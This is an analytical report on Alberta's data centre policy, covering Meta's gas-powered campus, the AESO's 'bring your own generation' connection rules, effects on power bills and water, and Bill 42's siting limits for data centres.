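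The provincial affordability minister's office replied that the institute had failed to account for Alberta's competitive market, according to CTV News. The government argues that high prices attract new plants, which then bring prices down, as happened after 2023. It also says some owners have considered shutting underused plants, which demand from data centres could keep open. Both arguments are reasonable over a decade but less helpful for 2028 to 2030, because companies can't build a large gas plant that quickly.

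Wind farms, solar farms and batteries can open sooner, and the Pembina Institute recommends removing the restrictions that slow them. Batteries would be especially useful in the few expensive hours when wind and solar output is low. The government also says that most households can choose a fixed-rate contract. This protects them until the contract expires, but a new one will reflect what the retailer expects to pay for power.

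Gas prices could also affect bills. Opposition leader Naheed Nenshi told CTV News that the 6 per cent transmission saving was "probably true", but that the premier also wanted higher gas prices, which would make electricity and home heating more expensive. The government says new demand will support gas prices. Greenlight alone should have little effect on them because it will use a small share of Canada's gas. But when gas plants set the pool price, an increase of only C$0.40 per gigajoule would add about C$2.80 per MWh and cancel the transmission saving.

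### What the permanent jobs are worth

The province describes the project's 300 permanent positions as good jobs "at zero cost to taxpayers". They will include technicians, electricians, network engineers and security staff, and they should be less exposed to swings in oil prices than much of Alberta's economy. Companies that cool and service data centres could also hire more people, since operators replace their computing equipment every few years.

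Three hundred jobs is a small number for an investment this size, but Meta expects the same number at its Indiana campus, so Alberta did not bargain badly on this point. If each job paid C$100,000 a year, the payroll would total C$30 million, less than the C$40 million the county hopes to collect in property tax. At the same pay, 3,000 construction workers would earn C$300 million a year, but only at the peak of construction.

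The claim of "zero cost to taxpayers" also leaves out electricity customers. At the low end of the Pembina Institute's estimate, every million households would pay an extra C$267 million a year, or C$890,000 for each permanent job. Even if bills rose by only C$20 a year after the transmission saving, those households would still pay about C$67,000 a year per job.

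## The rule that data centres bring their own generation

Now that the 1,200 MW of Phase 1 is taken, a developer has little chance of getting a large grid connection in Alberta soon unless it also adds a power plant. The province calls this policy "bring your own generation", or BYOG. Whether a second hyperscaler can do what Meta did will depend largely on it.

### From Bill 8 to the Data Centre Regulation

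The government introduced Bill 8, the Utilities Statutes Amendment Act, 2025, on 25 November 2025, according to RMA's *Bill 8* (2025). The bill set a direction but gave few details. Its two main aims, according to the Government of Alberta's *Powering new pathways for data centres* (2025), are to encourage data centres to bring their own generation and to make them pay for any transmission upgrades they need.

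The bill also let the utilities ministry decide which parts of the Electric Utilities Act do not apply to data centres, according to the law firm Lawson Lundell (2026). BLG (2026) saw an opportunity for developers with unusual connection and supply plans, but also a risk that data centres would face conditions that other large industrial users do not.

The ministry issued the Data Centre Regulation on 9 June 2026. In Phase 1, the AESO had allocated capacity proportionally, but under the Regulation it must prioritize some data centres over others. *Connecting Data Centres to the Grid* (Slipp, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant departure from the open-access principles that most provinces follow.

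The AUC normally considers whether a new AESO rule supports a fair, efficient and openly competitive market, but that test does not apply to rules made under the Regulation. This should speed up approvals, though it also removes one ground on which power companies and other large users could object.

The Regulation is in force, but the AESO still has to turn it into a working application process, which it calls Phase 2A. Several of the conditions that matter most to developers come from the AESO's June 2026 draft and could change. They include the 1,600 MW limit on temporary power and the decision to admit only gas plants.

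### Which data centres the Regulation covers

The Regulation applies to data centres that want 75 MW or more directly from the transmission grid. It covers cryptocurrency mines and cloud services as well as AI, and the AESO can lower the threshold if grid reliability requires it.

The 75 MW threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. *Alberta's BYOG Framework* (Kennedy, Ignasiak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AESO had already noticed more applications slightly under that size. The AESO can therefore count several requests as one data centre if the sites operate together, sit on the same or neighbouring land, or have the same owner. Two 70 MW buildings side by side would count as 140 MW unless the developer could show that they were physically, electrically, operationally and legally separate.

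### How tethering works

Tethering formally links a data centre's connection request to the generation meant to match its demand. The developer files one request for the data centre and at least one for the generation, then applies to link them. The requests then move through the AESO's process together. If the power plant is late, scaled back or abandoned, the AESO can delay or cancel the data centre's connection.

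The power plant can be anywhere on Alberta's grid, because its purpose is to add supply to the common market. But it must be able to reliably supply at least as much power as the data centre's maximum demand.

Under the Regulation, new power plants, new storage and expansions of existing plants qualify. So does an existing plant that the AESO declares "underutilized", which could help companies that already own plants with spare capacity. In July, the AESO was still asking in a consultation form, *Large Load Integration Feedback* (2026), how to define such a plant and whether to allow it at all. Such a plant adds no new capacity to the grid. The Pembina Institute warned that Alberta may soon need these plants for its other customers, and that reserving them for data centres could push up prices.

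In return, the AESO must process a tethered data centre's request ahead of those from large data centres without generation, and the data centre can apply for temporary power while its plant is under construction. Unless it gets that temporary power, it can't receive grid service until its plant has grid service, and the data centre's limit can't exceed the capacity of the generation in service.

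Other industries may also have to wait longer. Paul Barry, who heads an association of industrial power users, pressed the AESO on this at a session in June. AESO manager Chris Connoly said he expected new large loads to "proceed slower than they have historically" until the grid had more capacity. MacPherson (2026) reported in *ICYMI* that the AESO later gave the opposite answer in writing. Connoly's answer is more convincing, since a factory without its own power plant still needs spare grid capacity, which Alberta has already allocated.

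### What a developer must show

Under the draft process, the AESO would accept applications for six weeks about every nine months. Applicants would need control of a site, confirmation of municipal zoning and basic electrical diagrams. The AESO would then score them on their credit rating, their experience and how much of their equipment they had bought. Data centres would also score higher for securing fibre capacity, and power plants for securing their gas.

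A developer would pay a fee of C$15,000 per MW before the AESO studied its data centre's effect on the grid. The studies would take three to six months. The developer would get the fee back when it signed its demand transmission service (DTS) contract.

The fee is C$1.5 million per 100 MW, compared with the C$14 million per 100 MW in security that the AESO required in Phase 1. The AESO has also proposed security requirements for Phase 2A, so the total could be higher. But the fee alone would deter few speculative projects. The zoning requirement and the need to find a power plant should do much more to shorten the queue.

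Where the local grid can't serve every project that wants to connect, the AESO has proposed dividing the capacity among them proportionally, as it did in Phase 1. It also asked whether to use tie-breakers instead. Tie-breakers would make more sense for hyperscale projects, which need more than the partial shares that developers ended up trading in Phase 1.

### Temporary power and its limits

Bridging, the temporary grid power for tethered data centres, can last up to three years under each contract. The AESO has proposed a province-wide limit of 1,600 MW. Slipp and colleagues describe the 1,600 MW as already allocated, but the AESO was still inviting comments on the figure in July.

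John Mould of TD Cowen told Potkins that the 1,600 MW would probably be in addition to the 1,200 MW from Phase 1. The AESO can exceed its earlier limit because it can interrupt bridged load, unlike Phase 1's firm service, whenever supply runs short.

A data centre cannot draw bridged power until the AUC has approved all of its tethered generation. Developers would gain access to the 1,600 MW in steps, as they filed their power plant applications, obtained approval and started construction. A developer could probably reserve a share early but not use it before approval. The AESO can suspend or end the service if the developer abandons its generation.

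The order in which data centres lose power in a shortage has two stages:

1. If the AESO expects too little supply, bridged data centres must reduce their demand before anyone else.
2. If that is not enough, all large data centres must reduce theirs before other users do, even if their own generation is running.

Under the second stage, a company could spend billions of dollars on a power plant and still have to shut down its servers while the plant supplied other customers. Many data centre operators aim for 99.999 per cent availability ("five nines"), which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that a data centre with that goal will probably need backup power. Slipp and colleagues note that developers are usually willing to spend heavily but reluctant to accept a material risk of being cut off.

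The order of cuts is one of the best parts of the Regulation for everyone else in Alberta. It reduces the risk that homes and hospitals will lose power because the AESO connected too many data centres, but it does not protect them from the higher prices that bridging is likely to cause.

### An example with two gas units

Suppose a developer plans a 600 MW data centre and tethers it to two gas units of 300 MW each. The data centre is ready at the start of year 1, but the first unit opens at the start of year 2 and the second a year later. The AUC has approved both units, and the AESO grants all the bridging the developer requests.

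| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas generation in service | 0 MW | 300 MW | 600 MW |
| Allowed draw without bridging | 0 MW | 300 MW | 600 MW |
| Allowed draw with bridging | 600 MW | 600 MW | 600 MW |
| Bridged part of the draw | 600 MW | 300 MW | 0 MW |
| Share of the 1,600 MW limit | 37.5 per cent | 18.8 per cent | 0 per cent |

The developer's refundable fee would be C$9 million. Even at the low end of the federal cost estimate, the data centre would cost C$11.7 billion, so the fee is less than 0.1 per cent of the investment. Bridging is worth far more than the fee, because without it the whole data centre would stand idle for one year, and half of it would stand idle for a second year.

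The developer would use only two of its three years of bridging. But if the second gas unit opened two years late, at the start of year 5, the bridging would run out first, and the data centre would have to cut its draw to 300 MW for all of year 4.

The 1,600 MW limit would also fill quickly. Two projects like this one would take 1,200 MW in their first year, leaving 400 MW for all other developers. A project of Meta's size would take about 61 per cent of the limit.

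Bridging works best for a developer that gets its power plant approved well before its data centre is ready. The AUC approved the Greenlight plant in June 2026, and it is due to open in the second half of 2030, at least four years later. A data centre that was ready on the day of approval would use up its three years of bridging before such a plant opened. If the data centre took another two years to build, its bridging could last until about mid-2031, which would leave some room for delays.

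### Technical standards

Data centres on the transmission grid must also meet technical standards, and the AESO reviews them whatever their size. *Guide to AESO Connection Requirements for Transmission-Connected Data Centres* (Safari, Hajian and colleagues, 2026) explains that Alberta's grid is small and has only two alternating-current links to its neighbours, in British Columbia and Montana. When demand is low and wind and solar output is high, the grid can have very little inertia, meaning resistance to sudden changes. If a large data centre suddenly stopped drawing power, the surge could disconnect those links and set off wider outages.

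The AESO writes a specification for each project, which can cover how the data centre must respond to a disturbance, how it may reconnect afterwards and what data it must send to the grid's controllers. According to the guide, the grid can normally handle a change of 10 MW a minute from a data centre. At that pace, the 600 MW site in the example would need an hour to go from zero to full power, and Meta would need 97 minutes to reach 970 MW.

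AI computing does not naturally draw power at a steady rate. A training cluster's demand can drop by hundreds of megawatts "in an instant", according to Julia Matevosyan, the chief engineer of a non-profit energy research group, whom MacPherson quotes. Some owners may need batteries or software to smooth out their demand, which would add to their costs even if they had enough generation.

### Which rules apply to Meta

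Meta signed its 970 MW grid contract before the Regulation existed, and the AESO counts Phase 1 as complete. The conditions for obtaining a connection therefore do not apply to Meta, but some of the other new rules do.

| Rule | Does it apply to Meta's 970 MW? |
|---|---|
| Tethering and generation first | No. Phase 1 did not require new generation |
| Bridging limits | No. Meta has firm service |
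| Cuts before all other users, as bridged load | No |
| Cuts before ordinary users in a severe shortage | Probably |
| Technical standards | Yes |

The fourth answer is uncertain because the obligation applies to large data centres in general. Kennedy and colleagues mention no exception for older contracts, and it would be odd for the province to protect Meta's servers at the expense of households. But Meta could argue that it paid for firm service under different terms.

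Meta's gas plant is likely to open one to two and a half years after its data centre. That gap would fit within the three years allowed for bridging, but a bridging arrangement would have made Meta one of the first customers to lose power. Meta got the same head start without that risk under Phase 1, whose terms are no longer available to new hyperscalers.

An expansion that needed more grid power could bring Meta under the BYOG rules. Meta would have an advantage because the second phase of the Greenlight power plant is already approved, so it could meet the approval condition for bridging as soon as the plant's owners and Meta agreed to proceed.

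At a Calgary conference in September, Rachel Curran, Meta Canada's head of public policy, said Alberta had a regulatory environment that could attract hyperscalers (Lees and Kennedy, 2026, *Data Centre West 2026*). Meta's own arrival is weak evidence for this, because Meta obtained its connection before the BYOG rules applied. It would be stronger evidence if a company of similar size accepted interruptible power and agreed to be among the first to have its power cut.

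### The dispute over admitting only gas

The Regulation allows any kind of generation, as well as storage. The AESO's draft would admit only gas plants at first and exclude wind, solar, batteries and hybrid projects that combine them with gas.

The AESO's main reason is its "electrical island" test, which requires that a plant be able to support its data centre even if the two were cut off from the rest of Alberta's grid. A wind farm can't do that when there is no wind. The AESO told developers it would review the criteria at each intake and that new technology could widen the choice of generation.

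The Pembina Institute supports the BYOG policy but objects to the gas condition. *Bring Your Own Generation* (2026), its submission to the AESO, argues that the AESO should set a reliability standard and let any combination of wind, solar, storage, gas and flexible demand compete to meet it. The submission points out that Google is pairing data centres in Texas and Minnesota with such combinations.

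The institute also questions whether gas plants could pass the AESO's test. In 2025 Alberta's combined-cycle plants were available 85 per cent of the time on average, its gas-fired steam plants 82 per cent and its simple-cycle plants 62 per cent. If the two gas units in the example were available 85 per cent of the time, they could supply an average of 510 MW of their 600 MW capacity. The developer would need about 706 MW of capacity to have 600 MW available on average, and even that would not guarantee 600 MW at any given moment.

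This is a good argument for requiring more than one megawatt of gas capacity for each megawatt of demand, but it does not show that wind is as dependable as gas. Gas units usually break down at different times, so a spare can cover for one that fails, while wind farms across a region can all stop generating in the same cold spell.

The institute has a stronger case on hybrids. A project with enough gas capacity for its whole demand would still pass the island test if it also had wind farms, so excluding it does nothing for reliability. The wind farms would also reduce the amount of gas it burns. Hybrids with less gas capacity are harder to judge, since batteries that last a few hours would not power a data centre through several days of cold, still weather.

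The institute compares Greenlight, at about C$4 billion, with Alberta's 900 MW Cascade gas plant, which opened two years earlier and cost less than half as much. It attributes the difference mainly to a worldwide shortage of gas turbines. Wind, solar and storage could supply some power while developers wait for turbines. If a project still needs enough gas capacity to meet its full demand, though, a wind farm saves fuel but not the cost of the turbines.

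The institute cites a study by the Business Renewables Centre-Canada in which buyers matched 70 per cent of their hourly demand with renewable power, storage and flexible demand. This cost 40 per cent more than an ordinary contract that matches their use over a whole year. That may be a reasonable price for cleaner power, but the other 30 per cent of demand must still be met from elsewhere, so the study does not show that a portfolio could pass the AESO's test without substantial backup.

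Another of the institute's objections may matter more in the long run than the gas condition, which has drawn the most attention. The institute says the draft contains no lasting obligation once the data centre and its power plant are both running. The plant's owner could later retire it or run it differently while the data centre kept its grid connection. The institute wants the data centre to replace any lost generation, or reduce its demand, for as long as it uses the connection. That seems fair, since the data centre is allowed to connect early because it promises new supply.

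Some US grid operators offer data centres another option. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across part of the central United States, is developing a service that connects large users quickly if they agree to be the first to lose power in an emergency. Texas has a similar approach. Alberta's bridging works this way too, but only for three years and for data centres with a gas plant on the way. A permanent version could suit data centres used for AI training. The AESO has left flexible connections to a later stage, Phase 2C.

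### Why on-site power is still difficult

The data centre levy rewards companies for using power that never passes through the public grid, but Alberta's electricity law makes this difficult. The law requires generators and buyers to trade through a common pool, with only limited exceptions.

One exception is an industrial system designation, which suits sites such as refineries, where the power plant and the industrial process are closely connected. Kennedy and colleagues think typical data centres are unlikely to qualify. The other exception is an exemption for companies that supply their own power. It also has several restrictions, and it works most easily when one company produces power on its own land and uses it there. But in a data centre project, different companies may own the power plant, the building and the servers.

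Tethering does not solve this problem because it covers plants and data centres that both connect to the grid. In July 2026 the government was developing a separate "data centre designation" to make on-site supply easier. The designation would give data centres their own legal category, so they would not have to fit rules written for other industries. Its value will depend especially on whether the plant and the data centre can have different owners and whether they can sell surplus power to the grid.

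The designation could matter as much to developers as the BYOG process. A data centre with enough on-site power would not have to wait for bridging and could avoid most or all of the levy. If it stayed entirely off the grid, the 75 MW threshold would not apply to it either, though it would need spare generators for when its main plant was out of service.

### The delayed first intake

The AESO planned to finish its rules and open the first intake in August 2026. According to Lees and Kennedy, in early September it postponed the launch until later in the autumn, with the six-week intake to follow soon after. On 6 October, *Power proposal for data centres limited to natural gas* (Weisberg, 2026) still described the gas condition as a proposal.

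The first intake had apparently not opened by 19 November, when the AESO project page, last updated on 8 September, listed no final process or call for applications. There is no sign that the intake opened in the following two weeks.

Even if applications opened in early December, they would close in mid-January 2027. Studies would take another three to six months, so the first developers could expect contracts between the spring and late summer of 2027. If they then took 18 to 36 months to build, their data centres would open between late 2028 and the summer of 2030. A delay of a few months is not serious by itself, but hyperscalers are choosing sites now, and Alberta can't yet tell them exactly what they would have to do to connect.

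### Closing the gap on local networks

The Regulation's threshold counts only power that a data centre draws directly from the transmission grid. A developer could therefore avoid the BYOG rules by connecting to a distribution network, the lower-voltage system that delivers power to homes and businesses. The data centre would still draw on the transmission grid indirectly, through the local utility's substations.

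On 2 December 2026 the AESO announced a plan to close this gap, according to Calgary Dispatch's *AESO plans new power rules for data centres on Alberta’s local grids* (2026). Qualifying data centres on local networks would have to match their demand with new generation and meet technical standards similar to those for the transmission grid. Local utilities would have to file a separate request for each data centre, so the AESO would know how much load to expect.

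A data centre would also have to operate commercially on the local network for at least a year before it could ask to move to the transmission grid. Otherwise a developer could start on a small local connection and switch to a larger one almost immediately.

The plan is sensible, since ten 50 MW data centres put as much demand on Alberta's power plants as one 500 MW centre. But matching generation could be a heavy burden for smaller operators. A hyperscaler can sign a contract that pays for a large gas plant, while a company that needs 20 or 30 MW has much less bargaining power and may struggle to find a suitable contract. The rule's size threshold will therefore matter a great deal.

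The AESO intends to submit the rules to the AUC in January 2027 and ask for an expedited decision. It has not decided how to treat projects already seeking a connection, so some developers who chose local networks to avoid the BYOG rules may still have to find a power plant.

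## Local opposition and the siting law of December 2026

Alberta's power rules affect which data centres can connect to the grid, but they do little to reassure people who live near a proposed site. By the summer of 2026, local opposition had become a political problem for the government.

On 27 June 2026, eleven days before Meta's announcement, opponents of AI data centres protested at the legislature in Edmonton. A photograph in Ekelund's *Province says new data centre policies will address Albertans’ concern* (2026) shows a sign reading "No data centres, save our water". Johnson and Farrell's *Alberta government proposes data centre buffer zone for homes, some farm land* (2026) reports that people gathered in Morinville, a town surrounded by Sturgeon County, on 2 August to protest against Meta's project.

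The government held town halls to explain its approach and hear from residents. At the first two, people criticised Glubish, the technology minister, and demanded safeguards. Some said they did not trust the government to deal with environmental risks or water use (Farrell, *Alberta’s Smith to take part in virtual town hall*, 2026). On 27 August, hours before the third, the opposition New Democratic Party (NDP) called for a moratorium (The Canadian Press, *Alberta’s Smith to take part in AI data centre town hall*, 2026).

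Protests and town halls attract people with strong views, so they don't reliably show what most Albertans think. But a few determined neighbours can delay a project by opposing it before a council or a regulator, even if most of the province is indifferent.

### Municipalities and First Nations

Rural municipalities are divided because they gain property tax from data centres but also have to live with them. In a primer for its members, RMA (2026) said data centres offer a significant economic opportunity but bring problems with land use planning, servicing and other local effects. Sturgeon County supports the Meta project, but its mayor still wants action on the combined effects of development on roads, on emissions and on digital privacy. Calgary was studying its own land use rules for data centres in November, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta proposes 600-metre buffer for large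 data centres* (2026).

In June 2026 a First Nation called for a federal review of Wonder Valley, a very large data centre campus proposed in northern Alberta. The Environmental Law Centre's *Early indications are that environmental assessments are not being required* lists the call among several cases of local opposition. An environmental assessment makes a developer study a project's effects on water, air and wildlife before regulators decide. Without one, First Nations whose members hunt and fish on the land, and other neighbours, have less evidence for judging how a project would affect it.

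### How much water a data centre needs

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. An evaporative system passes warm water through moving air in a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. Each litre that evaporates removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. One megawatt of servers running all year would evaporate about 13 million litres if evaporation did all the cooling. Nvidia's estimate of 2.6 million gallons, or about 10 million litres, is in the same range.

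In a closed-loop system like the one Meta plans, dry coolers release heat much as a car radiator does and lose almost no water. But they take up more space, use more electricity for fans and work least well on hot days, though Alberta's climate helps with the last problem. The fans also make noise, so a rule that saves water can make a site louder for its neighbours.

Where a data centre gets its water matters as much as how much it uses. Since 2006 Alberta has accepted almost no applications for new water licences in the Bow, Oldman and South Saskatchewan river basins, which supply Calgary, Lethbridge and Medicine Hat. A data centre there would have to buy an existing licence or get water from a city or another licence holder. In a shortage, the holders of older licences get their water first. RMA (2025) warned that part of Bill 7, which dealt with water licensing, would let licence holders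 use more water at the expense of others in the same basin and appeared to undermine that order of priority. The same concern would apply to a data centre that bought a licence, although RMA was not writing about data centres.

The closures in the south do not affect Meta's site, which is in the North Saskatchewan basin, where new licences are still available. The company has also promised to use less water than a typical Alberta golf course, which is a low limit for a large data centre. A course that waters 30 hectares with 300 millimetres over a summer would use 90 million litres, less than 1 per cent of the nearly 10 billion litres that a one-gigawatt site with evaporative cooling would need.

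But the comparison leaves out the gas plant, which has to cool its steam. With cooling towers, a combined-cycle plant typically evaporates about 0.75 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. A plant of Greenlight's size at full output would evaporate about 6 billion litres a year, as much as nearly 70 of those golf courses use. Air-cooled condensers would cut this to almost nothing. The power plant's cooling system can therefore affect a river far more than the data centre's.

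### What Bill 42 says and what it leaves for later

The government responded to local opposition with Bill 42, the Energy, Environment and Utilities Statutes Amendment Act, 2026. It introduced the bill on 18 November, when 70 data centre proposals were under consideration in the province, according to Global News' *Alberta proposes data centre buffer zone near homes*. The bill also covers oil wells, forestry and illegal dumping. The legislature passed an amended version on 1 December.

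The government promised the "highest standards in North America", but cabinet has yet to make the regulations that would set most of the specific standards. Calgary Dispatch reports that the 10 MW threshold, the 600-metre distance and the test for exempting existing projects all depend on these regulations.

| Subject | What the act does | What the government plans to add by regulation |
|---|---|---|
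| Regulator | Lets the AUC become the principal regulator above a size threshold | A threshold of 10 MW |
| Distance from homes | Creates a framework for limits on sites | 600 metres |
| Farmland | Creates a framework for limits on farmland | A ban on the best land and on irrigated land |
| Cooling water | Lets the province set a standard | Use "close to zero", with measurement and reporting |
| Projects under way | Allows exemptions from some siting limits | The stage a project must have reached |

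As of 2 December, cabinet had not proclaimed the data centre provisions either, so councils were still deciding on data centres under their own bylaws.

Bill 42 also creates the "data centre designation" that the government was working on in July to make on-site power easier. The government now presents it mainly as a way to make developers pay for their own power infrastructure. These aims are compatible, but the designation could benefit developers as much as it benefits their neighbours.

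### The 600-metre rule

Under the Government of Alberta's plan, no one could build a data centre of 10 MW or more within 600 metres of a home, measured from the edge of the site. A square campus as large as Meta's would need about 15 square kilometres without homes, roughly twice the area of the campus. A 5-hectare site would need about 1.7 square kilometres, or 34 times its area. The rule would therefore be hardest on smaller data centres in and around cities.

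The government plans to allow some flexibility in the distance rule. A municipality could ask the AUC for a different distance if the data centre is smaller than 75 MW and has no power plant on site. A homeowner could also agree to have a data centre closer, provided the AUC validates the agreement. The plan also recognizes industrial zones, former industrial land and existing power stations as suitable places to build, but the government's summary does not explain how the distance rule would apply there.

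Sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a fan that measures 52 decibels at 150 metres would measure about 40 at 600 metres. That is about the AUC's basic night-time limit for homes in quiet rural areas. Noise from a large campus with many fans would fade more slowly, so 600 metres does not guarantee quiet. Glubish said the AUC would hold data centres to the same noise and light standards as power plants, which may protect neighbours of the largest sites better than the 600-metre distance does.

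Jorden Dye, director of the Business Renewables Centre-Canada, told Ekelund that the province was considering letting municipalities require setbacks of up to 1,500 metres between renewable energy projects and homes. A data centre could then be less than half as far from a house as a solar farm. That would be hard to justify, since a solar farm is quieter than a data centre with a gas plant beside it.

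### Farmland and waste heat

Canada grades farmland by how well it can grow crops, and Class 1 is the best. Alberta plans to keep large data centres off 10.2 million acres of Class 1 and 2 land, and off another 3.5 million acres of Class 3 land in 14 municipalities that have no Class 1 or 2 land. It would also protect 1.8 million acres of irrigated land. These figures add up to 15.5 million acres, but the government's total is "over 14 million", probably because some of the irrigated land is already counted in the other two figures.

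Data centres pose little threat to Alberta's total farmland. Even if developers built all 70 proposed centres on protected land, at 1,750 acres each like Meta's, they would use less than 1 per cent of it. The ban makes more sense as protection for particular farming districts, where one campus can break up neighbouring fields and bring heavy traffic. The ban still leaves developers plenty of poorer farmland and industrial land.

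The government also wants large data centres to be able to supply their waste heat to greenhouses, industry or homes. A one-gigawatt site running all year would release about 31.5 million gigajoules, in theory enough to heat about 300,000 houses that use 100 gigajoules each. But the heat from chips is low-temperature by industrial standards, and houses need most of their heat in winter. A rule that keeps data centres away from homes also makes it more expensive to pipe heat to those homes.

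Greenhouses are more promising customers because they can locate next to data centres. But the planned rule would only require a data centre to make its heat available, and nobody would have to buy it. Unless the regulations also require developers to find a user or pay for part of the pipe, many sites could comply by installing a connection that stays unused.

### From local councils to the AUC

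Until now, municipalities have decided whether their zoning allows a data centre, while the AUC has dealt with any large power plant attached to it. Once cabinet proclaims the new provisions, the AUC is to take the main role for data centres of 10 MW or more. Municipalities will remain responsible for smaller ones, and the environment ministry will still handle water licences and environmental approvals.

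RMA had already complained about "clawing back local autonomy" in its response to an earlier provincial law, Bill 28. It saw a pattern of the province giving municipalities more responsibility and less power. Bill 42 fits this pattern, because a county would still have to deal with the traffic and demand for services from a data centre it might no longer be able to refuse. Alberta's planning law already lets AUC approvals for power plants override local zoning. If the regulations treat data centres the same way, a council could argue against a project but not stop it.

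The change also has advantages for residents. A small county may have one or two planners to assess a project worth billions of dollars, while the AUC has engineers and noise specialists and can require evidence and question a developer at a public hearing. But voters cannot remove an AUC commissioner who ignores them, as they can a councillor.

In the Government of Alberta's announcement, several local leaders welcomed the bill. The mayor of Olds, where the AUC had rejected a large project, said the measures "appear to strike a reasonable balance". Amanda McDonald, who chairs a group of rural industrial municipalities, welcomed the commitments and said her group looked forward to reviewing the bill. These statements show that some municipalities like the government's aims, but the government chose which statements to publish and did so before the detailed rules existed.

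### Who is exempt

The government plans to treat data centres that are operating or under construction when the rules take effect as already approved. It would also exempt a project from the distance and farmland rules if it had reached any one of four milestones:

- a decision from the AUC;
- an AUC review under way;
- a signed demand transmission service (DTS) contract with the AESO;
- a municipal development permit.

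Meta's project should easily qualify for an exemption from the new rules. It has a signed 970 MW grid contract, the AUC has approved its gas plant, and construction has begun. The government told reporters that the rules would not apply to the project, according to Johnson and Farrell. This depends on the regulations, but the government calls the deal historic and is unlikely to deny it an exemption.

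It is less clear which other requirements Meta would have to meet. The government's summary explicitly exempts projects from the distance and farmland rules, but not from the water, noise and heat standards. If those standards apply, Meta should easily meet the one for water because it plans to use closed-loop cooling. Otherwise, its promise of low water use will be binding only if a permit or licence requires it.

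Having an AUC review under way is the easiest of the four milestones to meet, because a developer can start a review without permission to build anything. If that milestone is kept, developers with poor sites will have a reason to file before the rules take effect. The AUC can reject incomplete applications, as it did with one in March, and the regulations could set an earlier cut-off date. Without such a date, the law could encourage some of the projects it is meant to prevent.

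### The critics and the government's replies

MacPherson (2026), in *Alberta's ‘Raise the Bar’ Data Centre Promises Missing from New Bill*, found that the bill omitted almost all of the specific protections provincial leaders had promised. Legal analysts made a similar complaint in CTV News' *Alberta failed to provide meaningful safeguards for data centres* (2026). Governments often put technical limits in regulations because regulations are easier to update, and a water standard may well need updating. But a future cabinet could also weaken the 600-metre distance without a vote in the legislature. That distance is simple and central to the government's case, so the legislature could have written it into the act.

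The water standard has a larger gap, because it would not cover gas-fired power plants, according to Johnson and Farrell. The AESO's draft rules would initially require large new data centres to bring their own gas plants. A developer could therefore meet a near-zero standard for its servers while the plant next door evaporated billions of litres. The environment ministry would still decide whether to license the plant's water use, but that is a weaker protection than the standard the government has promised for the data centre.

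Dye welcomed the limits on water but said the bill did nothing about emissions. He told Ekelund that the proposed data centres would emit about 1.8 times as much as Canada's entire "energy grid". The figure is plausible if he meant the electricity sector, which emits roughly 50 million tonnes a year. The AESO was tracking about 28 gigawatts of proposed data centres in November (Potkins, 2026, *Alberta is bringing in rules to block frivolous data-centre proposals*). At Greenlight's emissions rate, that much gas power would produce about 88 million tonnes a year. But developers are unlikely to build most of those projects, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

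Heather Sweet, the NDP's agriculture critic, questioned whether the law would protect customers from higher power costs if developers built many smaller projects. The same problem could arise with siting. Ten 9 MW data centres would together use 90 MW, but each would fall below the threshold for AUC oversight. The province could count related sites together, as it already does for the 75 MW power rules.

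The argument over electricity bills continued after the vote. NDP member Kyle Kasawski said on 2 December that the law would let data centres use the grid before building their own power, and cited the estimate of up to C$460 a year in extra household costs. Glubish called such claims misinformation, according to Palliser Post's *NDP MLA challenges minister over data centre power costs* (2026). "Misinformation" is too strong a word, since the AESO itself expects temporary grid power to raise wholesale prices, and making developers pay for their own infrastructure does not prevent that.

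The government's better reply is that the new rules will save time. Glubish said they would spare communities like Olds from waiting "months and months" for a regulator to reject a badly placed project. A fixed distance does this well because residents can check it on a map. Avik Dey, the chief executive of Capital Power, said the law would build community trust and give investors certainty. Capital Power has an interest in the law because it sells power to Meta and hopes to put a data centre beside its Genesee power station, a type of site the government wants to favour.

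### Whether the law helps or hurts the bid

Alberta should lose few serious projects because of Bill 42. A hyperscaler needs a strong transmission connection, a gas supply and hundreds of acres, which it is more likely to find in an industrial zone than beside a subdivision. Meta chose land that the county had zoned for heavy industry decades earlier. Glubish told Potkins that the rules were aimed at "speculative plays" on "terrible sites". Without those, regulators would also have more time for projects that have a customer.

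The unfinished regulations are a bigger problem for developers. A company choosing a site in December 2026 can't be sure how the AUC will measure the distance, what cooling it will accept or whether a permit the company gets now will count. The AESO's intake for new grid connections is also late, so a hyperscaler is unsure about both power and land. If the province publishes both sets of rules early in 2027, the delay should do little harm.

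In the long run, the law could make the bid easier to sustain, because keeping data centres away from homes and good farmland removes two of the easiest reasons to oppose them. A gigawatt campus takes years to build and decades to pay for, so its owner has to expect changes of government. The NDP has already called for a moratorium, and Alberta's next scheduled election is in October 2027. Potkins suggests the government may want to avoid a backlash against AI infrastructure like the one in the 2026 US midterm campaigns.

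Power bills are harder to deal with than noise or poor siting because higher electricity prices affect customers across the province, not just the people who live near a data centre. If prices rise sharply when Meta begins drawing power in 2028, the siting rules will do little to protect the next project from public anger.

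## Other data centre projects in Alberta

Alberta had about 70 data centre proposals under consideration in November 2026, according to Global News. Meta's is the only Alberta project known to have a hyperscaler as its customer. Others could have one too, because developers often keep a customer's name secret, as Greenlight's did for about nine months.

As of 3 December 2026, no hyperscaler other than Meta had publicly committed to a campus in Alberta, although several power companies near Edmonton were trying to reach similar deals. The table lists eight other projects, starting with those that have secured the most.

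| Project and developer | Proposed size | Power source | Secured so far | Known customer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL-3, Rocky View County (eStruxture) | 90 MW | Probably the grid | C$750 million investment decision | Rents space to other companies | Opening planned for 2026 |
| Boreal Technology Hub, Keephills (Brookfield and CPP Investments) | 230 MW, later up to 1,600 MW | Grid, with power from TransAlta | 230 MW of grid capacity; zoning; a preliminary power deal | None | Development permit application expected |
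| Wonder Valley, near Grande Prairie (O'Leary Digital) | 7,500 MW, as announced in 2024 | Mainly gas on site | A water licence, under challenge | None | Licence dispute |
| Genesee (Capital Power) | Up to 2,000 MW | Gas | Land beside a power station | None; talks with several hyperscalers | Waiting for Phase 2 |
| Lynx, Sturgeon County (linked to Pembina) | Up to 3,600 MW | Proposed gas plant nearby | 134 acres of land | None | Early filings with the AESO |
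| Several sites (Beacon AI Centers) | At least 1,500 MW in total | Grid requests | Places in the connection queue | None | No known construction |
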